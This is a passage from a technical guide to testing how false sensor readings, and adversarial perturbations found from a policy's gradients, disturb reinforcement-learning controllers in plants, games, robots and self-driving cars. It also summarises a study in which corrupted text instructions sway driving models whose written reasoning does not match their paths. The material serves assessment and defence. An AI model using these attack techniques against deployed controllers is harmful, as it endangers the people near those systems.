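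A learned controller can also be weak near steady state. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) trained policies on recorded start-ups and grade changes of a simulated polymer reactor. These policies performed worse near their setpoints and settled with a lasting offset. An assessor should therefore ask for the distribution of the training data instead of assuming that the controller is weakest during transients.

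Even a policy trained on many setpoint changes may never have encountered one with a frozen sensor. The gap between setpoint and reading shrinks after a normal step, but stays the same while the reading is held. For a policy with memory, a long run of identical readings after a step may be a new input, and the policy's response could differ from the constant action of 50 in the worked example.

### Operating moments that a test plan must cover

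Steady running provides the baseline. Tests should then repeat the same false readings in at least four other situations, with several starting times in each.

- **Start-up.** The plant crosses a wide range of states, and the policy's gain may differ in each. The Tennessee Eastman results say nothing about this phase, because the model starts from preset operating values. According to Durkin and colleagues, plants have long relied on a few expert operators for start-ups, so there may be few consistent records to train on. Both the tutorial's reactor and the polymer reactor benchmark include a start-up that testers could use.
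- **Setpoint steps.** Tests should cover the largest permitted step in both directions, since limits and actuator range are rarely symmetrical. Some faults should begin before the step and last through it, and others should begin while the plant is moving. The hold has to last longer than the plant normally needs to reach its setpoint, or the test may end before the harm begins.
- **Load changes.** These include changes in production rate, feed and demand. Maximum production deserves its own runs because the actuators may have little left for corrections. Operators can also change the load while a reading is frozen, so the tests should include a load change in the middle of a hold.
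- **Recovery from a disturbance.** A plant that is still returning to its setpoint has less room for a second displacement, and a running sum or a recurrent network may still carry the effects of the first. In one simulation by Krotofil and Cárdenas, the reactor needed up to three hours to regain normal pressure after two hours of false readings. A second fault should therefore start at several points during the recovery, as well as after it.

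The previous section's minimum number of lost updates has to be recalculated for each of these situations, using the plant's actual distance from the edge of its safe range at that moment.

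## The per-step view from game-playing agents and what carries over to plants

Much of the research on false readings in learned policies began with video games, in which a network receives the screen image and outputs a joystick movement. The early studies used three quantities that do not apply directly to a plant: a limit on how much each observation could change, the number of steps at which it changed, and the drop in the final score as a measure of harm.

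### From every frame to a single step

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, trained networks to play four Atari games and then altered every frame the networks received. They used each network's own gradients to find the alteration that would most disturb its choice of action. In one set of tests, no pixel could change by more than 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is about a quarter of one grey level in an 8-bit image and too small for a person to see. In many cases, these alterations still cut the average score by half or more.

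Concentrating the same total change in a few pixels did even more damage. In one example, the altered pixels formed a false ball below the real one. A concentrated change is closer to a typical plant fault, in which one instrument is badly wrong and the others are right. The size limit comes from research on image classifiers, where the aim was to fool the network without a person noticing. The nearest equivalent in a plant is an alarm threshold.

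Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested how often frames must be altered for an attack to work, using only the game Pong. Altering every tenth frame had little effect. When they computed a new alteration every tenth frame and also applied it to the frames in between, the policy did as badly as under constant attack. This shows that one fixed error can keep working while the picture changes. It doesn't show that grouping errors makes them worse, because the second test altered ten times as many frames as the first. In a third test, altering about 120 frames per game that the network rated as promising did far more damage than altering 125 evenly spaced ones.

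In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) limited the number of frames altered as well as the size of each alteration. They altered frames in which the network strongly preferred one action to another. Across five Atari games, altering about a quarter of the frames lowered the score as much as altering all of them.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of attacked steps much further by predicting the consequences of wrong actions a few steps ahead. In the driving simulator TORCS, attacking one step was usually enough to make the car crash or lose control. Pong and Breakout took two steps. A second method, which needed no knowledge of the task, took three steps in those two games and between one and five in four robot tasks in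 the physics simulator MuJoCo.

Unlike the earlier counts, these mainly measure how many completely wrong actions the plant can withstand, because the prediction assumes that a false observation can make the policy take any action. An assessor can calculate this without the network. If the self-regulating example plant starts at rest and its actuator is limited to 20 units, one second of the worst action moves it by 0.2 units. Moving it by 15 units takes about 140 seconds of that action without a break.

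### Where a plant differs from a game

An Atari policy picks one of a few actions, so a small error either leaves its action unchanged or switches it to a different one, as with an on/off heater controller. Kos and Song mapped the actions chosen for slightly altered versions of a single Pong frame and found that very similar versions could lead to different actions. A policy with a continuous output usually changes that output in proportion to the error. With a gain of 4, a reading error of 0.1% of the sensor's range moves the example plant by at most 0.08% of that range.

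The number of inputs matters too. If the error in each input to a linear function is limited, the output can change by at most that limit times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The Atari networks of Huang and colleagues received four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs. If the weights had an average size of 1, an error of 0.001 in every input could change the output by up to 28. With 16 plant measurements and the same average weight, the change would be at most 0.016. Random errors mostly cancel when added, which probably explains why Kos and Song's policy coped with random noise of up to 0.02 but failed under computed changes of 0.001. A plant controller that works from camera images has the same weakness as the game networks, and a test with random noise would probably miss it.

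Unlike a lost point in Pong, which is permanent, a displaced temperature can return to its setpoint. Plants also have irreversible events, such as a spill or a burst vessel, but a false reading causes one only if it moves the plant far enough.

Steps also differ in length. Sun and colleagues put a MuJoCo step at about 4 milliseconds, so five steps take 20 milliseconds. In the heated tank, five steps take five minutes. Even for a single plant, the number of steps depends on how often the controller reads its sensor. If the example policy took ten readings a second instead of one, a ten-second offset would cover 100 steps instead of ten and still move the plant by just over 3 units. Comparing an error's duration with the loop's time constant is therefore more useful than counting steps.

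A game score is a sum, but summing a plant's deviations over time doesn't show whether it crossed a safety limit even once. The heated tank accumulates the same total deviation when it runs 2.6 degrees too warm for 100 minutes as when it runs 26 degrees too warm for ten minutes, but only in the second case does it exceed the safety switch's 75 °C threshold.

Finally, a per-step size limit does not account for whether successive errors push in the same direction. The example plant shows how much direction matters when every reading is wrong by exactly 10 units.

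| Sign of the error | Displacement of the plant |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 8.0 units |
| Random at each step | 1.3 units (typical) |
| Reversed at each step | 0.20 units |

All three patterns satisfy the same limit, yet the first moves the plant 40 times as far as the last.

### Games have dynamics too

Despite these differences, inertia does not make plants safe. The car in TORCS has mass, and one wrong step could still wreck it. Once a car is moving the wrong way, its mass keeps it moving that way, as happened with the trolley after its sensor had recovered.

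The car was most vulnerable near corners, where Sun and colleagues describe it as unstable. Its training had rewarded speed, so it probably had little grip left there for corrections. An actuator that is already close to its limit when a false reading arrives has the same problem.

Games can also absorb errors. In a Pong example from Lin and colleagues, altering a frame while the ball was far away did not affect the score, but altering one just before the ball arrived made the policy miss. The paddle is a small plant, and a false observation loses a point only if the ball arrives before the policy can move the paddle back into place. Similarly, a false temperature reading causes a shutdown only if the tank reaches its limit before the controller recovers.

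The MuJoCo results fit this explanation. In the standard versions of these tasks, a run ends when the pendulum, the one-legged hopper or the two-legged walker falls over, but the cheetah-like robot can continue from any position. Sun and colleagues needed two steps for the pendulum, one for the hopper, three for the walker and five for the cheetah. The number of steps needed seems to depend partly on whether the task contains an event that cannot be undone, though four tasks are too few to prove this.

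The game studies and a plant assessment therefore differ mainly in what they measure. Sun and colleagues came close to the plant view in their calculations for TORCS, where they predicted the car's path with and without a wrong action and compared its distance from the centre of the road three steps later. An assessor needs this comparison of two runs, but three steps are too few to show whether a gap will close again. They also tried using the reward for this purpose, but predictions of it became inaccurate over longer periods. Their published results are still mostly average scores and numbers of steps.

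The choice of measure changed which parts of the track looked dangerous. Lin and colleagues' measure, the strength of the network's preference for one action, pointed to a straight section, where the policy could earn a high reward. Sun and colleagues' measure, the predicted distance from the centre, pointed to the approach to a corner. With the preference measure, Sun and colleagues needed about 80 of 400 steps to do the damage that one step did with their own. The comparison isn't exact, because the 80-step figure comes from a separate policy with only a few steering positions. It still suggests that a network's confidence is a poor guide to the plant's safety margin. In other driving tests, which the next section describes, errors in a policy's output did not predict crashes.

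### Limits that cover more than one step

The per-step view remains common. *Gimitest* (2026), which presents a tool for testing learned policies, describes adversarial testing as making a limited change to each input that lowers the total reward. The 2025 survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* sorts attacks by the type of perturbation and its target, such as the state, the action or the reward, not by how long the error lasts.

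*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perturbations that can change freely at every step, those that can change only slowly, and those that stay fixed for a whole run. Perturbations that are free at every step can build up until the policy reaches a state from which it cannot recover, so training against them may make it too cautious. Fixed ones usually leave the task solvable, but they can miss weaknesses that appear only in particular states.

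Their examples of fixed and slow perturbations change the simulated physics, and the ranking does not carry over to sensor errors. For the self-regulating example plant, a fixed sensor error (a constant offset) does at least as much harm as any other pattern of the same maximum size, so allowing the error to change at every step does not make the worst case worse.

Schott and colleagues also propose a limit that depends on the state. They compare a robot in open terrain, which can lose most of its sensor information and still recover, with one on a narrow bridge, where the same loss makes crossing virtually impossible. At each state, they allow only perturbations that satisfy

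achievable return ≥ worst-case return + α × (normal return − worst-case return)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. If the best achievable return is 100 normally and 20 under the worst perturbation, α = 0.5 means that a return of at least 60 must remain possible. The authors designed this limit for training, and it still uses a summed reward. An assessor could apply the same idea to a plant by setting the tolerated sensor error according to the distance left to the edge of the safe range.

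The idea of limiting how fast an error can change is older. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give two conditions:

|error now| ≤ ε

|error now − previous error| ≤ δ

The first condition is the usual limit, ε, on the size of each error. The second prevents sudden jumps by limiting the change from one step to the next to δ, which was a fifth of ε in most of their tests. If δ is more than twice ε, the second condition has no effect. They argue that a steady push in one direction is harder for a robot to resist than pushes that alternate between left and right. In their simulations, a walking robot trained against worst-case errors at single steps tended to fall to one side when the errors were linked over time.

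On a slow plant, the second condition mainly rules out harmless errors. Suppose the example plant's sensor error can reach 10 units but change by only 1 unit a second. An error that climbs to 10 units and stays there moves the plant by 7.5 units in a minute, compared with 7.6 for one that jumps to 10 immediately. The limit does exclude the rapidly alternating error, which had almost no effect.

For some plants, a rhythmic error is worse than a constant one. The slow rhythmic error that made the trolley resonate moved it two and a half times as far as a constant error of the same size. The rhythmic error never changes by more than 1 unit a second, so it also satisfies the second condition. Tests of a plant that tends to oscillate should therefore include slow rhythmic errors as well as constant ones.

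Liang and colleagues also varied δ. Against one policy, the attacks did most damage when δ was about 0.02 and became weaker as δ increased. A larger δ permits every error that a smaller one does, so the worst possible error cannot become less harmful, and the search must have become worse at finding it. An assessor who searches through freely changing errors and finds little harm may likewise have missed a slow drift, which is easy to test separately.

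*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies linked errors to controllers that learn to earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. The cost is a running total of penalties, such as those for speeding or leaving the permitted area. In this version, the limit on how much the error can change from one step to the next rises during the run. The table gives the average cost for policies trained against errors chosen separately at each step.

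| Simulated task | Cost under separate errors | Cost under linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, circular course | 8.6 | 25.3 |
| Ball, straight run | 4.6 | 29.3 |
| Car, circular course | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Car, straight run | 0.44 | 0.36 |

In the two ball tasks, training against separate errors gave much less protection against linked ones, while the car tasks showed almost no difference. Results also varied widely between runs, and the two kinds of attack had different aims, since the linked errors were meant to lower the reward as well as raise the cost. For policies without this training, linked errors raised the cost from 11 to 242 in the ball's straight run, left it almost unchanged on the ball's circular course, and lowered it from 26 to 3 on the car's circular course. The results justify testing both kinds of error but don't show that linked errors are always worse.

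A safety cost can also mislead, because it is summed over the whole run. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that false observations could greatly increase safety violations while barely changing the task score. The total cost could fall as control got worse, because some runs ended early. For example, a 300-step run with violations in 10% of its steps has 30 violations, while a run that crashes after 60 steps with violations in 40% of them has only 24.

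For a plant with a shutdown limit, an assessor should record the largest deviation as a fraction of the distance to that limit, and the time of the first crossing, if any. A run that ends early then counts as a failure at a known time instead of lowering the total.

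## Measuring whether a trained loop damps or amplifies

An assessor who has the trained policy and a simulator of the plant can measure the effect of a false reading by running the simulation twice, once with the false reading and once without, and comparing the runs. This works for any policy, including one whose weights the assessor cannot inspect, and it doesn't need a linear model.

### The paired-run test

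1. Choose a starting state and a random seed, the number from which the simulator generates its noise and disturbances. Run the trained policy with true readings and save the plant's state at every step.
2. Restart from the same state and seed and run again without changing anything. The two runs should be identical. Any difference between them is random variation that the seed does not control, and the test cannot reliably detect effects smaller than that.
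3. Restart once more, give the policy false readings for a set time, and then let the true readings resume. The simulated physics must use the true state throughout.
4. Subtract the first run from the third. Record the largest gap, the time the gap takes to shrink into a small band and stay there, and the closest that the disturbed run comes to any safety limit.
5. Repeat with other durations and error sizes, with errors in both directions, and at each of the operating moments described earlier, such as start-up and setpoint changes.

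If the false readings begin partway through a run, the restart has to restore the policy's memory and any running sums as well as the plant's state. Disturbances, sensor noise and the policy's random choices should each have a separate random number generator. If they share one, an extra draw in one run changes all of that run's later noise, and the gap between the runs then includes chance differences as well as the effect of the false readings.

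The next table shows the test on the unstable example plant, with a closed-loop factor of 0.95 and a sensor that reads 10 units too high. The actuator limit is the same as before, so the point of no return is 10 units from the setpoint.

| False readings last | Largest gap | Room left | Time to return to within 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2.2 | 7.8 | 16 s |
| 20 s | 4.9 | 5.1 | 38 s |
| 30 s | 8.1 | 1.9 | 87 s |
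| 35 s | 9.4 | 0.6 | 146 s |
| 37 s | 9.8 | 0.2 | 215 s |
| 38 s | No limit | None | Never |

As the duration increases from 35 to 37 seconds, the largest gap grows by less than half a unit, but the return takes over a minute longer. A steep rise in return time with duration is therefore a warning that the plant is close to a point of no return, even if nobody has worked out where that point is.

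### Reading the curves

Plotting the logarithm of the gap against time, starting when the true readings resume, shows whether the loop damps or amplifies. For the self-regulating example plant with a policy gain of 4, the plot is a straight falling line, and the gap halves every 14 seconds. A line that keeps rising means that the loop amplifies. With several states, the line may rise for a while before it falls, so the first few points aren't enough to tell whether the loop damps. If the gap levels off well above zero, either the plant has settled in a different state or the two runs are wandering independently.

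One can also plot the largest gap against the duration of the false readings. With a constant offset, the curve for the self-regulating plant levels off at 8 units. With a held reading that leaves the action wrong, the curve is straight for an integrating plant and bends upward for an unstable one.

Changing the size of the error shows whether the hand calculations still apply. In a linear loop, doubling the error doubles the gap. In the table above, doubling the error to 20 units leaves the first two rows unchanged, because the actuator is already at its limit. A sudden jump in the gap as the error grows suggests a switching point or a region where the policy gain is much higher.

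### What can make the test misleading

A score may not show a growing gap, because many states can earn the same reward. If a reactor's policy is rewarded only for product concentration, the temperature can drift toward the shutdown limit while the score stays high. The assessor should therefore compare every state variable that has a safety limit, whether or not it appears in the reward.

A simulator with the wrong lags can give the wrong answer. Suppose the self-regulating example plant has 5 seconds of dead time, but its simulator has none. A policy with a gain of 50 recovers within a few seconds in the simulator. On the real plant, where the highest stable gain is about 29, the same policy makes the plant swing more and more widely until the actuator reaches its limits. Comparing the simulator with a recorded step response from the plant would reveal the error. It also helps to repeat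 the paired runs with each lag changed by its largest plausible error.

Runs that are too short miss late effects. The trolley in the hand calculations was farthest from its mark 13 seconds after its sensor had recovered, and windup kept one actuator at the wrong limit for nearly five minutes. Slow growth is even easier to miss. A gap of 0.01 units that grows by 1% a second takes almost eight minutes to reach 1 unit. A run should last several times the longest time constant in the loop, including that of the policy's memory.

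### The largest Lyapunov exponent

Once the true readings resume, the two runs have the same policy and the same physics, and differ only in their states. Whether the effect of a brief false reading fades then depends on how the loop treats a small difference in state. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this as an average rate:

λ = (1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / gap at the start)

for a very small starting gap and a very large t. If λ is negative, nearby runs converge, and if it is positive, they separate. In a loop with one state, λ is the logarithm of the size of the closed-loop factor, so a factor of 0.95 gives −0.051 per step.

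If the exponent λ is positive, the gap doubles every 0.693/λ steps, which is about every 4 steps when λ is 0.16 per step. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses 1/λ, here about 6 steps, as the horizon beyond which predictions become effectively meaningless. In practice, the horizon also depends on the size of the starting gap. At this rate, a gap of 0.0001 takes about 58 steps to reach 1. Making the sensor ten times as accurate postpones that by only 14 steps.

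The simplest estimate, as *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, starts two runs close together and measures how fast they separate. Every few steps, the program resets the gap to its original size without changing its direction, then averages the growth rates between resets. Without the resets, the gap would soon reach the plant's range of movement and stop growing. If a gap of 0.0001 grew at 0.16 per step and stopped at 1, the average over 1,000 steps would be only 0.009.

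A plant with several state variables has as many exponents as variables, one for each independent direction of deviation. To estimate all the exponents, the program follows one small deviation per variable and regularly makes the deviations perpendicular again, because they would otherwise all turn toward the fastest-growing direction. The sum of the exponents is the rate at which a small cloud of states changes in volume.

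*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) uses this sum to classify loops whose largest exponent is positive. It calls the loop unstable if the sum is also positive, and chaotic if the sum is negative, meaning that nearby runs separate but remain within a bounded region. But a negative sum doesn't guarantee such a bound. A stick balanced upright on a pivot with friction has one positive exponent and a negative sum, yet it falls over. The assessor therefore also has to check the plant's actual range of movement.

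### What trained policies do to small deviations

Young and Pugeault measured these exponents on seven simulated tasks. Three are simple: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four are making a two-legged walker stand, walk, and run, and making a cheetah-like robot run. The simple plants have four state variables each, and the robots have 18.

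They trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, using three random seeds for each task. SAC and TD3 learn from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 learns a model of the plant and trains its policy on the model's predictions. For every trained policy, they started from 20 states, shifted each one by 0.0001, and followed the deviations for 1,000 steps with a reset every 10. They also ran each plant with no control action, and the largest exponent was zero in every task.

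With SAC and TD3, the largest exponent was negative on the three simple tasks, so small deviations faded. Dreamer V3 had slightly positive exponents even on those tasks. On the four robot tasks, all three algorithms gave a positive largest exponent and a negative sum. In one example, SAC controlled walkers whose starting torso angles differed by about a thousandth of a degree. Their movements differed significantly after 50 steps, and so did their total rewards.

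Young and Pugeault attribute the good results on the simple tasks to the rewards, which are high only when the plant stays in one place. A walking reward, by contrast, may depend only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so the policy isn't rewarded for correcting a leg that is slightly out of position. A plant controller rewarded for only one of several variables may likewise leave the others uncorrected.

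The average scores showed little sign that deviations were growing. Dreamer V3 scored 949 out of 1,000 on the walking task, although deviations there doubled about every four steps.

### Training against divergence

Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training to reduce the exponent. The algorithm's learned model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. The modified training makes three predictions from each state and penalizes the policy for how much they vary, both in the predicted plant states and in the model's internal state. The policy therefore learns to prefer actions that keep the predictions close together. The table gives the exponents per step.

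| Task | Exponent without penalty | Exponent with penalty | Doubling time without | Doubling time with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 21 steps | Gap shrinks |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 | 0.023 | 28 steps | 30 steps |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 47 steps | 29 steps |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 4 steps | 11 steps |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 4 steps | 5 steps |
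| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 5 steps | 6 steps |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 21 steps | 24 steps |

With the penalty, the exponent fell a lot on two tasks and slightly on four, but rose on the pole swing-up. Only the point mass ended with a negative exponent. Scores changed by between −8% and +11%, so the penalty did little harm to performance.

Young and Pugeault then added random noise to every observation. The penalty clearly improved Dreamer V3's scores on four of the six tasks. The exceptions were the running cheetah and the standing walker, even though the standing walker's exponent had fallen the most. Scores improved on the pole swing-up, where the exponent had risen. A lower exponent therefore didn't reliably predict a better score under noise. The two measurements can disagree because the exponent describes the effect of one tiny deviation, while the noise test applies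 large errors at every step, so neither can replace the other.

A follow-up, *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026), produced much larger reductions. It first trains a policy normally, runs it from 128 starting states and keeps the run with the highest reward. It then trains the policy further with a new reward for staying close to that run and moving along it. Because this reward covers every observed variable, the policy can no longer leave a leg out of position without losing reward.

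With SAC, the exponent on a running humanoid robot fell from 0.206 to 0.004, which lengthened the doubling time from about 3 steps to about 170. The exponents fell at least sevenfold on all six tasks but remained slightly positive. With PPO, another common training algorithm, the reductions were much smaller, and the exponent for the walking task rose slightly, from 0.046 to 0.053, a change within the variation between seeds. The method also needs a good reference run. If the plant starts far from that run, or the run passes through states that the actuators can hardly influence, the policy may not converge to it.

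### Divergence without failure

A plant can still work when the exponent is positive. When Dreamer V3 balanced the pole, two runs that began almost identically became quite different, but both kept moving within a region of high reward, and the average score was 979 out of 1,000. A walking robot could also place its feet differently in two runs and stay upright in both. That may be good enough for an operator who only needs to keep the plant within its limits.

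Divergence can be part of safe behaviour. Nasir and Zenati (2025), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, calculate the exponent for each starting state over a fixed number of steps. They expect a safe policy to produce high values around obstacles, because two robots that start side by side may safely pass an obstacle on opposite sides and end up far apart. They therefore treat strong separation at the edge of an unsafe area as a sign of a good safety margin.

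Convergence can be harmful, too. Nasir and Zenati also look for "trap" states, where many runs end although the goal is elsewhere. The exponent may be low near such a state. The humanoid results in *GIFT* seem to contain an example. Before the extra training, PPO's exponent on the walking task was 0.012, compared with 0.192 for SAC, but PPO scored only 28 points out of 1,000 and SAC scored 920. PPO had barely learned the task, and its exponent may have been low because a robot lying on the floor moves predictably.

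Some diverging runs, however, end in failure. In one run of the same walking task, a small deviation grew until the SAC-trained humanoid fell over, while the version with extra training stayed upright from the same start. Across the three humanoid tasks, the extra training raised SAC's scores by 9% on average, which Young and Pugeault attribute to fewer falls. Most of that gain comes from the running task, where scores varied widely between seeds.

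The objection is therefore right that failure means crossing a limit, but a positive exponent still affects how much testing is necessary. If the loop damps errors, nearby starting states give similar results, so a modest number of paired runs can represent many others. If it amplifies them, a tiny change in the starting state can change the outcome, so one safe run is weak evidence that the next will be safe. The assessor then needs many runs and should look at the whole distribution of closest approaches to the limit. If none of 300 independent runs crosses the limit, the crossing rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, for starting states and errors like those in the test. A formal bound would avoid this dependence on sampling, and *ContractionPPO* (2026) trains a walking robot's policy together with such a bound.

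### Large output errors that the loop absorbs

Testing a network on recorded data is easier than running the whole loop, and much of the research on driving has relied on it. The usual measure is the error in the network's output, such as the share of images in which it misses an object. Several studies have compared this measure with how the vehicle then behaves.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested stop signs printed with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to make object detectors miss the signs. They filmed the signs from a road at distances of 4 to 45 metres and measured how often each of four detectors found them. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with a complete control system, including a tracker, a planner and a PID controller for speed. The tracker briefly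 keeps an object in its records when the detector misses it.

The detectors missed the altered signs between 5% and 71% of the time, averaged over all distances, depending on the detector and the pattern. Yet the simulated car never ran a stop sign at the tested speeds of 25 to 35 miles an hour. Most of the misses happened far from the sign, where the car did not yet need to brake. Stopping from 30 miles an hour takes about 15 metres, and one detector still found the altered sign 90% of the time at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had it in memory before the car had to brake.

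Each speed had only ten runs, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 26%. The simulation also dropped detections independently. With a 60% miss rate, the chance of missing all of six given consecutive frames is only 5%. Real misses may cluster, and a tracker is more likely to lose the sign during a long gap.

The result also depended on the brakes. Wang and colleagues repeated the test at 35 miles an hour with one detector and several tracker settings. When the car could brake at 6 metres per second squared, it always stopped. At 3.4, it ran the sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. The stopping distance is about 20 metres with the stronger braking and 36 metres with the weaker, and this detector missed nearly all the altered signs beyond 30 metres. The detector made the same errors in both cases, but the car with weaker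 braking had to detect the sign from farther away.

Wang and colleagues then designed patterns that worked mainly at the distances that matter for braking. The detectors' overall miss rates rose by about a third, while the rate of stop sign violations rose from zero to around 70% on average. An average miss rate doesn't show at which distances the misses occur, so an assessor should ask for the error rate at each distance and compare the distances where it is high with the stopping distance.

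The loop did not damp every earlier attack. In the same simulator, a published shirt pattern that hides pedestrians from detectors led to collisions in about 47% of runs. The finding that detector errors had no effect on driving therefore applies only to the stop signs and settings in the main test.

### Small output errors that end in a collision

Tests on a real car have shown the opposite mismatch. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied 72 kinds of sensor error to two driving systems. One is a network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. The other uses LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, and has separate software for detecting objects, planning and steering. They first used recorded data to measure each error's effect, then checked whether the car's computer could apply it in real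 time, and finally drove a Volkswagen Passat at 20 kilometres an hour along a public street with parked cars.

The two kinds of test often disagreed:

| Sensor error | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, high-pass filter | Mean squared steering error of 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest severity |
| Camera, simulated raindrops | Mean squared steering error of 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
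| LiDAR, impulse noise | Kept 96% of detections | Failed at all three severities |
| LiDAR, reduced point density | Kept 74% of detections | Completed the route at the highest severity |

For the camera system, the rank correlation between steering error on recorded data and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For the LiDAR system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. The recorded data were therefore somewhat useful, but none of the five camera errors that looked worst on recorded data was among the five worst on the road, and for LiDAR only two of the five were.

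Timing may explain part of the mismatch. In the LiDAR runs that did not fail, the detector kept on average at least 94% of its detections of vehicles within five metres, whatever the sensor error. But vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from its output during the drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that such gaps can cause a collision or keep the planner from settling on a path. The same number of misses gives the same average over frames, whether they are scattered or come together at a bad time.

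The car could complete the route even when control was poor. With one change to the image contrast, it reached the end, but its steering command jumped from frame to frame more than in any other completed camera test. A paired-run test would detect this if it recorded the actions as well as the car's position.

These results come from one car on one street at low speed, and the paper reports a single outcome for each error and severity, so some of the disagreement may be chance. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test lower severities if a system passed at the highest one, even though a few errors had their strongest effect on recorded data at a middle severity.

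They also retrained the camera network on images with artificial errors. The retrained network completed all 15 drives in normal conditions, on wet ground, in glare, and with mud or raindrops on the windscreen. The original completed four of 15. Closed-loop tests can therefore reveal large differences between policies even with few runs.

### Reasoning that does not match the driving

Some newer driving models write out their reasoning before they choose a path. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can be judged by how sensible that reasoning looks, using NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers left the camera images intact and corrupted the written instructions with scrambled words, random capitals and typing errors. The false input is text rather than a sensor reading, but it also reaches the car through the model's actions.

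Tests on recorded scenes used up to 100 corrupted versions of the text for each scene. Corrupting the text could substantially change some part of Alpamayo 1's reasoning in 76% to 89% of scenes, depending on the part, but could move its planned path by more than a metre in only 34%. The two changes were only weakly correlated. The written reasoning sometimes changed while the path stayed the same, and the path sometimes changed a lot when the reasoning changed little. An assessor therefore cannot use sensible reasoning as evidence that the car will follow a safe path.

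In 50 simulated drives, Teymoorianfard and colleagues used a version of the paired-run test. They ran each drive with clean and with corrupted text, and calculated at each step:

excess deviation = distance from the reference path with corrupted text − distance from it with clean text

A drive counted as affected if the average excess stayed above a threshold over a window of consecutive steps. This happened in 72% of drives with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5, even though each step used only one random corruption. Subtracting the clean run's error removes errors that the model makes anyway. But if the clean run is a metre to the left of the reference path and the corrupted run is a metre to the right, the excess is zero although the cars are two metres apart. Measuring the distance between the two runs avoids this problem.

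Far fewer drives ended in a crash. For Alpamayo 1, successful corruptions added about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and some corruptions made this less frequent. Teymoorianfard and colleagues don't count this as an improvement, because a small change to an already unstable drive can replace one failure with another.

Single runs in traffic can be just as hard to interpret. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two driving systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one simulated route of 1,130 metres. They corrupted the camera images at every step, every fourth step or every eleventh. With one kind of image distortion at medium severity, Transfuser scored 70 out of 100 when every step was corrupted, 100 when every fourth was and 22 when every eleventh was, so the rarest errors seemed to do the most harm. Interfuser scored 74 with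 clean images because it drove too cautiously and ran out of time, but it scored 100 in several runs with corrupted images.

The likely reason is that a small change in speed makes the car reach a crossing at a different moment and meet different traffic. The failures did not show up in the average distance from the lane centre either. In one test, Transfuser's score fell from 100 to 5 while that distance rose only from 0.23 to 0.26 metres, because the car stayed in its lane but committed several infractions. Repeating each pair with many seeds and starting times would show how much of such a difference comes from the false readings and how much from the traffic.

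## Changing the loop so that false readings fade, and proving that they do

If tests show that false readings push a plant too close to its limits, engineers can filter the readings, restrict the action, limit the policy's gain or move a sensor. Each change has drawbacks, and some reduce the effect of short errors but increase the effect of long ones.

### Filters and rate limits

A low-pass filter sits between the sensor and the policy. At each step it moves its output part of the way toward the latest reading:

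filtered value = α × previous filtered value + (1 − α) × reading

With one reading a second, α = 0.905 gives the filter a time constant of 10 seconds, and α = 0.98 gives it about 50 seconds. A rate limit acts on the policy's output and caps how much the action can change from one step to the next. The table shows how far the self-regulating example plant moves under each remedy when its sensor reads 10 units too high and the policy gain is 4.

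| Error lasts | No remedy | 10 s filter | 50 s filter | Action limited to 1 unit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 10 s | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 60 s | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Permanently | 8.0 | 8.2 | 9.5 | 8.0 |

All three remedies work well against a single wrong sample but do almost nothing against an error that lasts a minute. A filter passes a constant error unchanged, and a rate limit only delays the controller's response to it.

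The filter also makes the policy act on old information, which reduces the damping of the loop. The effect is barely visible with the 10-second filter, but the 50-second filter makes the loop oscillate. The plant swings past its resting point with a period of nearly four minutes, and the swings fade with a time constant of 67 seconds, compared with 20 seconds for recovery without a filter. Because of the first overshoot, a permanent error moves the plant by 9.5 units before it settles at 8.0. The loop also handles real disturbances less well. A load change that would push the uncontrolled plant 10 units off target now moves it by up to 3.1 units instead of 2.0.

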